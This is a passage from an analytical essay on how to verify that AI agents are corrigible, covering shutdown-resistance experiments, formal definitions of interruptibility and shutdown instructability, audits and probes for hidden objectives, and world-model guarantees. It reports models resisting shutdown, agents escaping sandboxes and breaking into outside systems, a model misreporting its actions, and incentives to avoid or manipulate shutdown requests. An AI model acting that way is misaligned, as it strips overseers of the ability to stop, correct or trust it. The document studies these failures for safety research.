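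Import AI (2025) reported that in the first round, in May 2025, all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied when told to allow the shutdown. That result did not carry over to the next Grok model. Thorstad describes a later version with thirteen models, in which the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when not told to comply. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

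How often Grok 4 resisted shutdown depended heavily on how Palisade phrased the instruction and where it appeared. When the instruction said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, the rate was still 67%. Telling the model that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%. But when Palisade moved an instruction to comply into the system prompt, where developers put standing rules that should carry more weight, the rate was 97%, according to News Ghana.

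Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's rule. The model complied:

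- in 7% of runs with no instruction about shutdown;
- in 84% when the instructions told it in advance to allow a shutdown;
- in 100% when they also made clear that this took priority over the maths problems, and that it should comply by running the command.

The model still complied in every run when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

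This is strong evidence against a survival drive as the main cause in this environment. Palisade doesn't accept that ambiguous instructions fully explain the resistance. Its own clearer prompts had reduced resistance without ending it, and Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes its researchers as concluding that the proposed explanations "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's prompts and confirmed that they reduced resistance less than its own did. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Palisade saw more resistance when it told models they would "never run again". The two groups' results are compatible if such a threat matters only when the instructions are ambiguous.

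For an operator, though, confusion is hardly better than a survival drive. Google DeepMind's researchers found instructions that worked every time only after reading the model's reasoning in the runs that had failed, and someone who gives an agent a new task usually can't do that beforehand. The researchers similarly say it is hard to be sure that instructions cover every situation an agent may meet. Their 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3% for those exact instructions and maths problems, but the rate was 16% when the instructions were a few sentences shorter.

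A commenter on the post argued that explicit instructions can suppress each known case of resistance but leave the underlying reasoning in place, so resistance would reappear in a case nobody had covered. The experiment can't test this because, although the team's wording also worked on two other models, the environment was the same.

Thorstad is also wary of generalizing from Palisade's work because it covers a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and because one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained when models were instructed to comply. Biyani and colleagues' results weaken the last point, since every model they studied refused at least once, but support him on how rare refusals can be when a request is clear and signed. His point about harm still applies because their tasks were ordinary software work.

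An agent's conduct may also depend on whether other AI systems are present. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) by Yujin Potter and four co-authors, which Biyani and colleagues cite, reportedly found that the presence of another AI system sharply changed how often models tampered with a shutdown. Palisade and Biyani and colleagues both tested agents on their own. If the reported finding is right, such tests would be weak evidence about an agent that works in a team.

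### Agents that left their authorised scope

In 2026, several agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, in conditions that the testers had not planned for. These cases bear on whether agents respect limits set by authorised people, which is close to what corrigibility requires, although none of them was about an agent refusing a request to stop.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills internally, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had some reason to expect this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act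 on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

Anthropic then went through its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also from Anthropic, attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in that environment. It also mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

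A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar says that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. According to Anthropic's description, which the letter quotes, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

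Mythos 5 did something harmful because it thought it was in a test, whereas people who worry about evaluation awareness mostly expect a model to behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Testers who let an agent attack simulated targets rely on it to notice when the targets are real, and its record in simulations is no evidence of whether it will.

Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as blaming a failure of operational security, along with "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

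In another case, in September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to work offline but got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

These incidents are good evidence that an agent can do something more serious than anything found in testing. Anthropic assumed otherwise, or at least acted as if it had, and was wrong. The incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the companies haven't said how many comparable runs went well. In most cases the models were also running without their usual safeguards, so ordinary users would not have been using the same agents.

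### A case where tests stopped a release

Developers can also act on warning signs found in tests. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

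The decision shows that tests work well against faults common enough to turn up in a sample. But nobody will find out how often the shelved version would have overstepped in real use, so the case doesn't show that test results predict how often such faults occur there.

It also shows how the conditions for corrigibility can conflict in training. The new model was less likely than its predecessor to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that, according to Jain, keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles remains difficult. Training that makes an agent more persistent could undo good conduct that an earlier version had shown in the same tests.

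### A design that would show transfer

To find out whether good conduct carries over, testers have to hold back whole kinds of situation. If Biyani and colleagues had picked a tenth of their tests at random and set them aside, those tests would have involved the same tasks and the same six requests as the rest, and Qwen would have done about equally well on both. The held-back part has to differ in the way that a new workplace differs, for example in the type of work, the wording of the request, how it arrives, or whether other agents are present. Call each such kind of situation a family. The experiment would then go as follows:

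1. The developers train and adjust the agent on some families, then freeze it.
2. A separate group, which has had no part in the training, builds new families.
3. Before anyone runs the new tests, the developers state the highest refusal rate they expect in each new family.
4. The testers run the agent and compare the results with the predictions.

The published results allow a crude test of whether good conduct carries over. A prediction that each model's Terminal-Bench rate would be no higher than the worse of its SWE-bench and SWE-chat rates would have failed for six of the seven models. For Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, the actual rate was about twice the predicted maximum. Tripling the predicted maximum would have been enough for those three, but not for Grok 4.6, which went from no refusals to 0.4%. Including one more family, unsigned requests, would have made the prediction fail for Fable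 5 too, the only model for which it had held.

Three families of test situations are far too few to estimate how well good conduct carries over to new ones. If an agent stays within its limit in three families drawn at random, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it would exceed the limit in fewer than about 63% of all families. Bringing that bound below 5% takes 59 families without a failure.

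The test also needs controls. Some of the agents should be trained to misbehave outside the familiar situations, like Santos-Grueiro's model with its switch. If those agents pass, a pass for a normal agent means little. Some of the requests should be fakes planted in files, so that an agent can't pass by stopping whenever it reads the word "stop". In some families, the agent should be able to interfere with the request before it arrives, as Palisade's models could. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their tests.

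A family of test situations can serve as a held-back test only once. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added to its checks a misconfigured hacking challenge that can't be solved within the rules. The addition is sensible, but once developers adjust a model in response to it, a pass shows mainly that the adjustment worked for that challenge. Evidence about how the model will behave in the next unexpected situation would have to come from a family the developers haven't seen.

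Such an experiment would not require very many tests. Checking that an agent refuses fewer than 1% of requests in a family takes about 300 tests on separate tasks, with no refusals. For 59 families that makes 17,700 tests, less than a third of what Biyani and colleagues ran. It would be much harder to find 59 kinds of work that differ from one another as much as Terminal-Bench differs from SWE-bench and that resemble what operators will ask of the agent.

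## Whether to check behaviour or intent

Tests on held-back kinds of work would measure what an agent does, but some researchers think corrigibility is about what an agent is trying to do. Some agents in Biyani and colleagues' tests agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. They failed on a *behavioural* definition of corrigibility but may have passed on an *intent-based* one, since they may have been trying to stop and picked the wrong command.

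Many definitions mix behaviour and intent. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to shut down on request, which is behaviour, but also not to "attempt to manipulate or deceive" its programmers. Carey and Everitt point out that formalising this ban on attempts would probably require a formal account of intent. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, similarly asks for agents that don't *try* to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed.

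Other accounts concern only intent. In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a corrigible agent as one that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes and stay in control of it. Max Harms, who runs a fund for corrigibility research, would make corrigibility the agent's only aim. The agent would seek to leave its *principal*, the person it serves, free to fix flaws in the agent and in what it does.

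The aim of remaining correctable is appealing because it covers situations nobody has listed. Preserved access, for instance, doesn't require an agent to repair a failing mail server, but an agent that wanted its principal to be able to correct it would repair the server or warn her. However, an aim is hard to observe. Carey and Everitt prefer a behavioural definition partly because people can test it without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything.

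### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. If the conversation continues, half of its users gain 1 and the other half lose 1. If the chatbot shuts down, they all get 0. The chatbot can first manipulate the user, which reverses the user's request. It can then obey the request or do the opposite.

| Chatbot's policy | User who benefits | User who doesn't | Average |
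|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | continues, +1 | stops, 0 | +½ |
| Manipulates, obeys | stops, 0 | continues, −1 | −½ |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | continues, +1 | stops, 0 | +½ |
| Doesn't manipulate, does the opposite | stops, 0 | continues, −1 | −½ |

The chatbot that manipulates and then obeys does whatever its users ask and still harms them on average. So Carey and Everitt add two conditions to obedience. Let *H* = 0 mean that the person requests shutdown, *S* = 0 that the agent and any helpers have shut down, and *U* how good the result is for the person, with 0 as neutral. The three conditions are:

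- **Obedience**: $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. If somebody sets the request to "shut down", the agent certainly does. The "do" means that this also covers requests the person would not in fact have made.
- **Vigilance**: the person requests shutdown whenever $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{info}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \text{info}]$, that is, whenever stopping is better on average, given what she can see. She may also request it more often than that.
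- **Caution**: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. Shutting the agent down doesn't leave the person worse off than neutral on average.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Without caution, an agent could meet the other two conditions and still take over a company's payroll in such a way that stopping it would be worse than letting it continue. A vigilant person would then never ask it to stop, however badly it did the job.

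Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable agent has a non-negative expected benefit for the person. Suppose an email agent works properly four times in five. Letting it continue is then worth 6 and stopping it 1. Otherwise it is deleting the wrong messages, and letting it continue costs 30, while stopping it costs 2. The proof compares this agent with one that always shuts down:

1. When the agent is deleting the wrong messages, a vigilant supervisor asks it to stop and an obedient agent stops. The result is the same as always shutting down, −2.
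2. When the agent works properly, the supervisor either stops it anyway, which again gives the same result, or lets it continue, which is better.
3. So the person does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, which is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. Caution requires this figure not to be negative, so the agent's real average can't be negative either. Here it is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 if she stops it only when necessary.

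If nobody watches while the supervisor is at lunch, the average falls to 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 30 = −1.2, although the agent is as obedient as before. Of the three conditions, only obedience is mainly about the agent. Vigilance depends on the supervisor, and caution depends on what happens to the work when it stops. The agent can affect both, for example by reporting clearly or leaving its work in good order, but an inspector who examines only the agent can't confirm either. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and call shutdown instructability a joint property of the agent and the human. If the operator gives the agent to a new supervisor, the guarantee doesn't apply until someone has checked her as well.

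The definition also permits more concealment than it should. Suppose the agent sends the same cheerful report whether or not it is deleting the wrong messages, and that the loss from letting the deletions continue is 20 instead of 30. Given that report, continuing is worth 0.8 on average and stopping 0.4. A supervisor who lets the agent continue therefore counts as vigilant, and the agent passes, even though she would have stopped it one time in five if she had known about the deletions. She still benefits on average, as the theorem says. But Carey and Everitt also write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't withhold information to avoid shutdown, and this one seems able to. They do grant that an agent could still manipulate people in other ways, for example by curing cancer while also manipulating them into giving it more computing power.

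Vigilance and caution would be hard to measure because both depend on *U*, what is truly good for the person. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, but note that anyone who knew *U* could instead build an agent that maximises it. In practice, testers could estimate caution by stopping the agent at random moments and assessing the damage. They could estimate vigilance by having experts with full information review a sample of the cases in which the supervisor let the agent continue. Both methods rely on people's judgement of what counts as damage.

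Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit guarantees the other. An agent that always asks before acting can be corrigible and still do harm if its supervisor approves everything, and an agent that never asks can do a lot of good without being corrigible. This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's theorem, which also assumes vigilance and caution, neither of which is among the five conditions of corrigibility. To prove that his own design is beneficial, Nayebi assumes both and applies their theorem. A developer who has verified corrigibility therefore still has to show that a competent person is supervising the agent.

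Two of the chatbot's policies are equally good for users. One leaves the user alone and obeys her, and the other manipulates her and does the opposite of what she says. In effect, the manipulative chatbot works out what is good for the user and acts on that. Carey and Everitt distinguish the policies by asking what would happen if the user changed her mind. If she came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would score −1, whereas shutting down would score 0.

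They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would still do at least as well as shutting down after any change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. Testers can apply a rough version of this test by having people make stop requests that seem unwise. An agent that acts on its own view of people's interests would tend to ignore such requests.

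### Two agents that stop whenever asked

Suppose two agents process invoices for a company, and each has stopped every time anyone asked. The *deferring agent* stops because an authorised person asked it to. The *calculating agent* aims to process as many invoices as it can. It processes 100 an hour and expects to process 10,000 more. It thinks there is a 50% chance the company would replace it if it ignored a request, so by ignoring one it would process 5,000 fewer invoices on average. By stopping for an hour it processes only 100 fewer, so it stops.

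On an intent-based definition, only the deferring agent is corrigible. Carey and Everitt's definition may or may not separate the two agents, depending on which situations their model includes. If the company only ever stops the agents for an hour, both are obedient. If the company sometimes retires an agent for good, the calculating agent would lose all 10,000 invoices by stopping and only 5,000 on average by refusing, so it would refuse and isn't obedient.

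An operator can look for this difference without seeing inside either agent, by varying how much an agent would lose by stopping. The calculating agent accepts any stop shorter than 50 hours. Both agents would therefore obey stops of an hour, a day and two days, but a three-day stop would reveal the difference. Palisade and Google DeepMind ran experiments of this kind using threats of permanent shutdown, with mixed results.

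The method has two limits. The calculating agent's threshold depends on how likely it thinks replacement is, which testers don't know. If the agent can tell that the three-day stop is a test, it may obey because it expects developers to retrain or replace an agent that fails. The test results would then fit both agents equally well, as the non-identifiability theorem implies.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". The calculating agent partly supports this. A company that never stops its agents for more than two days can rely on this one to stop, as long as the agent's estimate of the risk of replacement doesn't change. But retirement is an input that matters, and a company that had seen only short stops would have no reason to expect trouble with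 it. Knowing an agent's motive is useful in practice mainly because it helps testers decide what to test. Someone who knew that this agent was counting invoices would test a retirement order first.

An agent whose motives look right can also behave badly. Carey and Everitt analyse agents built on utility indifference, which have no incentive to influence whether a shutdown request arrives. Such an agent effectively plans as if no request will come, so it may create helpers that ignore requests. A variant called causal indifference makes the agent plan for both possibilities but ignore its own influence on which one happens. This fixes the helper problem, but the agent still has no incentive to keep the person properly informed. Carey and Everitt can prove that either design is shutdown instructable only by assuming that indifference keeps the person vigilant. An inspector who checked only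 for an incentive to resist shutdown would approve both designs despite these problems.

### What inspection can contribute

If tests can't distinguish the two invoice agents, the remaining evidence is inside them. The easiest place to look is the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Google DeepMind's team used this reasoning to find out why Gemini had failed to stop. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. For example, the models that Heidari and colleagues studied rarely mentioned signs of a test, even when their internal activity reflected those signs.

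A more thorough approach is to audit a model for hidden objectives. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed a reward model (the system that scores answers during training) would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three found it, using the training data, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and a method that breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

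This is good evidence that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often audits succeed. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All the teams also examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise can't show how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model without it. And the objective had left traces in the training data because the researchers had put it there, whereas the calculating agent's goal might have arisen from ordinary rewards for processing invoices, with no document that describes it.

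Probes, which are classifiers like the one Heidari and colleagues used, take less compute. Also in 2025, Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in a version of Meta's Llama model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers judged this insufficient as a defence.

One reason is that if 10 answers in 100,000 are deceptive, such a probe raises about 1,000 false alarms to find those 10. Another is that the calculating agent need not deceive anyone. It could process invoices and stop on request for years without making a false statement. An auditor could ask it why it stops and apply the probe to the answer, but this would help only if the agent lied.

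Auditors would prefer a probe for deference itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), whose work *Functional Emotion Without Character* summarises, propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a real representation of something:

- *Accuracy*: the readings are reliably correct.
- *Coherence*: they stay the same when someone rephrases the input.
- *Uniformity*: one way of reading them works across subjects.
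- *Use*: changing the state changes what the model does.

Accuracy is already a problem for deference probes. To train one, researchers need some examples where they know an agent stopped out of deference and others where they know it was calculating. So far they can get these only by deliberately building both kinds of agent, and a probe that separates the two kinds may be detecting some other difference between them.

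According to Zare's paper on functional emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) altered internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed how often the model cheated to obtain reward, resorted to blackmail or told people what they wanted to hear. Because the researchers intervened on these representations, their result is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation found with a probe. Similar experiments could test whether an agent's stopping depends on a representation of the request to stop or of its own losses. But a feature labelled "honesty" may play a different role in the model than its name suggests, and a disposition spread across the network may not show up as a single feature.

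In September 2026 Zare proposed a perturb-and-release test of whether a disposition is stable. Researchers would push the relevant representation away from its usual state, hold it there, then stop and see whether the agent returned to its earlier conduct. The original prompt and any reward cues would have to be absent during the recovery, since they could restore the conduct by themselves. A single push would not show stability, because any system drifts back when the push ends.

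The design needs, as a control, a system that behaves identically in ordinary tests but acquired that behaviour differently, for instance through a prompt instead of training. If both systems recover equally well, the test has not distinguished them. Zare reports no results and warns that a harmful disposition can be as stable as a good one.

The two invoice agents illustrate that warning. After a disturbance, both would probably go back to stopping on request, because stopping is still in the calculating agent's interest. The test could tell them apart only where stopping isn't in that agent's interest, such as after a retirement order. An ordinary test would also work there, unless the calculating agent recognised it as a test. The proposal may be more useful for detecting obedience that depends on a phrase in the prompt, since that obedience should not return once the phrase is gone.

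For now, inspection is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. An auditor can discover that an agent is counting invoices, which a thousand obeyed requests would not have shown. The auditor learns much less from finding nothing, because nobody knows how often these methods miss a hidden aim in an agent that researchers didn't build as a test case.

### What to do when the principal dies

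Even perfect knowledge of an agent's aims would not always settle what it should do. Harms (2026), in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, considers an agent that watches its only principal die. Some years earlier, he had proposed that the agent should quickly leave a note, finish any order it was carrying out, and shut down, unless the principal had named a successor or left other instructions. He had proposed the same response if the principal had been missing for a long time without explanation.

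In November 2026 Harms wrote that he had changed his mind and now thinks it more corrigible for the agent to become passive, meaning it stops acting on the world but stays aware and able to think. If the agent is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily while it is still listening. He also describes a debate with somebody who holds a view close to his old one. They were discussing an agent that concludes, when it first starts, that its makers left an important part of corrigibility unspecified. Harms considers the two cases analogous.

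Other definitions don't resolve the disagreement. The five conditions imply that the agent should carry on with its task, since no shutdown request has arrived, but neither side recommends that. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, a passive agent and one that has shut down do equally well if they leave the world in the same state. Finishing the last order is riskier than either, because nobody is there to ask the agent to stop if the work starts to go wrong.

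Verification needs a correct answer for each situation it covers. A tester who took the correct answer from Harms's earlier account would fail an agent that followed his current one. She could look for a rule that fits both accounts, such as "apart from leaving a note, take no further action in the world until an authorised successor gives an instruction". But the earlier account also has the agent finish its current order, which this rule forbids. Harms would make corrigibility the agent's only aim, so his change of mind is about what that aim means, not just about an unusual exception.

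Agreement on one specification doesn't seem close. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, names Hudson's transformation as perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but sees no huge leap in the understanding of corrigibility. Anyone who claims to have verified an agent's corrigibility therefore has to say which definition they used, because each calls for different evidence:

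| Definition | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues' five conditions | Proof that the agent obeys every request, creates only helpers that do, and gains nothing by preventing or provoking one | One ignored request, or an agent that gives something up to change the chance of a request |
| Thornley's three-part definition | Proof of shutdown whenever the button is pressed, and evidence that the agent never tries to affect the pressing | One ignored press, or one attempt to prevent or cause a press |
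| Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability | Certain obedience, a supervisor who never misses a necessary stop, and evidence that stopping does no harm on average | One ignored request, one missed stop, or average harm from stopping |
| Carlsmith's standard of safe instruction-following | Safe conduct on every input that matters, once someone has listed them | One unsafe response to such an input |
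| Christiano's and Harms's intent-based accounts | No available method, though tests that vary the agent's incentives and inspection of its internals can add support | Repeated signs that the agent works against correction, since a single failure may be a mistake |

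## Which environments a guarantee should cover

Under any definition of corrigibility, a guarantee also needs a class of environments. Its general form is "for every environment *e* in class *E*", so "this agent is corrigible" is neither true nor false until someone specifies *E*.

Suppose the toy agent's three features are whether there is a request, whether a supervisor is logged in, and whether the inbox is large. Its rule is to stop on request unless the inbox is large and no supervisor is logged in. A company could use it in any of four settings:

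| Class | What it contains | Does this agent obey every request? | Policies (of 256) that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | A supervisor is always logged in | yes | 64 |
| Small mailboxes | The inbox is never large | yes | 64 |
| Guarded mailboxes | Software opens a large inbox only while a supervisor is logged in | yes | 32 |
| Everything | All eight combinations | **no** | 16 |

A salesperson could truthfully call this agent corrigible in any of the top three settings, but a customer with a large inbox who sends a stop request from home would find that it doesn't stop. A guarantee for a class of environments also covers every class inside it, so guarantees for wider classes are more useful, but fewer agents meet them.

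### Every computable environment

The widest class that researchers have used contains every environment a computer program could simulate. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this class to study how interruptions affect what an agent learns. For example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a higher reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, someone has to switch it off and carry it in. These interruptions make trips outside look less rewarding, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable agent might learn to disable the switch.

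An interruption temporarily replaces an agent's policy with one the designers chose, such as stopping all movement or stepping back from a cliff. "Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent *safely interruptible* if the bias that interruptions introduce fades, so that in the long run the agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each state. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. During an interruption that is the forced action, so Sarsa's estimates reflect any reward lost to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its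 updates use an action the agent would have chosen itself. These proofs apply only to environments with finitely many states where the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover irreversible accidents.

An agent that takes into account the reward it loses to interruptions can avoid them without touching a button. In one example, an agent earns 0.9 a step if it stays where it is. It can earn 1 a step on a route through a place where an operator can interrupt it, but it loses that step's reward if interrupted. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so staying is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the other route is worth at most 1 now, 0.25 for the next step and 0.5 for all later ones, or 1.75. So the agent stays where nobody can interrupt it, and its record would contain no disobedience because it was never interrupted.

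Orseau and Armstrong prove that one idealised agent is safely interruptible in all computable deterministic environments. It has a list of all such environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits what it has seen, and sometimes explores at random. (AIXI, a better-known ideal agent, is a poor candidate because it doesn't explore enough.) No computer could run the idealised agent. The guarantee is weak because the agent's average loss from the bias shrinks to zero eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. The proof also requires interruptions to fail sometimes, so the agent can keep exploring. At step *t*, an interruption fails to take effect immediately with probability 1/ln(*t* + 1). This probability is still about 7% after a million steps, and it doesn't fall below 1% until about step 10⁴³.

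Orseau and Armstrong also compare the agent with the best policy from the same situation, so an agent that has already wrecked the warehouse can pass if it then does as well as any policy could from there. Some allowance like this is unavoidable when the class of environments is this wide, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't know which mistakes are permanent.

### Finite environments that the agent sees only in part

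Nayebi's negative result, that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions, concerns finite *partially observable Markov decision processes*. These environments have finitely many states, the agent's actions affect what happens next, and the agent gets only clues about the current state. An email agent that can't tell whether its supervisor is at her desk is in such an environment.

A guarantee about a whole class of environments is false if it fails in one of them. Nayebi's negative result uses environments where the agent can overwrite its own reward, so it doesn't apply if a developer can show that her agent can't do this. His positive theorems cover only off-switch games, a much smaller class that excludes any deployment where the person's "off" command might not reach the agent.

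### Non-hostile universes

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the environment can't alter the agent's program. Holtman, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, puts the agent's reward function inside the world, where other things can change it. He imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that gets into the agent's computer and scrambles the reward function by chewing the wiring. No agent can be corrigible in that universe, so no guarantee of corrigibility can cover every possible environment.

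A subtler case is the Bribal Cat. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. His safety layer, which compensates the agent for the press, kept it from lobbying people to delay the button. The Cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it removed the layer's correction. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied for a later press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. But he warns that such a large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites. It would also invite extortion, because the agent would make concessions to avert even an unlikely threat to its reward function.

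Holtman therefore proves corrigibility only for universes that meet certain constraints. The most demanding is that the agent's best actions always include one that is sure to leave its reward function unchanged. Another is that the rest of the world responds the same way whatever reward function the agent has, though an improved version of his design doesn't need this constraint. Interfering with the button must also leave the agent worse off. In one simulation, a 1% gain in that step's car production was enough to make the agent press or disable the button.

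To check the most demanding constraint for a real factory, someone would have to know the agent's best action in every possible state of the world, including the state of the people in it, whom Holtman's model treats as physical processes like the weather. Designers can use the constraints to identify what to protect the agent from, but nobody could confirm that a particular workplace meets them.

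### A model of the world

Developers can also write down a model of the agent's surroundings and prove that the agent is safe in every case the model allows. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The specification can include counterfactuals and hyperproperties, so preserved access (the requirement that an agent not lower the chance of a successful stop request) could be one. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

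| Level | World model | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The simulator's predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | The learning method and the tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
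| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The physics, and the facts about the starting state |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Nothing about the world |

The Weasel rules out level 5 for corrigibility as a whole, but a system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for sensors and weaker models for social matters. They also think engineers could soon build AI hardware with a provable remote kill switch, which would need only a simple model of the world.

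People are the hardest part of the environment to model. The model can include everything a supervisor might do instead of predicting what she will do, and the verifier then has to prove that the specification holds in every case. If those possibilities include approving every request without reading it, no proof can rely on her approval. Including more possibilities makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but fewer agents can be proved to meet the specification.

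The guarantee also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate, an agent that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a system has a one in a thousand chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error but only a 37% chance of completing a thousand. To reach 99% over a thousand steps, the error rate has to be about one in 100,000 per step.

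Measuring ε on ordinary data isn't enough. Holtman points out that an agent with an imperfect model has an incentive to find and exploit errors wherever the model's predictions are too favourable, unless its designers make it discount uncertain predictions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, also warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. Errors in observation, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

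There has been some progress on learned models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a simplified model and measure how much it differs from the original, and others that guarantee safe improvements to a policy. It proposes combining such methods so that an agent refines its model together with a version that software can verify. This is still a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that it works for an agent with access to someone's email.

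One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would itself show that accurate models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because a plan needs accurate predictions only along the path the agent intends to take, whereas a guarantee needs them wherever the agent might go. People may also be unable to audit the AI system's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

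### A distribution or a list

Testers usually work with a fixed distribution of situations, and their bounds on the failure rate no longer hold if that distribution changes. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume it will change, partly because powerful AI systems create new situations themselves. They also note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release.

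The narrowest class is a finite list. A tester can run a deterministic agent on every item and be certain of the result, but she can't be certain about any situation that isn't on the list. An operational design domain, the set of conditions a manufacturer designs a driverless car for, lies between a list and a model. It has explicit limits but contains far too many situations to check.

For an operator like Yue, a bound that holds today for mailboxes like hers is more useful than a theorem about all computable environments that holds only in the limit. The most useful class of environments to cover is probably the smallest one she can be confident of staying in.

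### What changes when the circumstances are named

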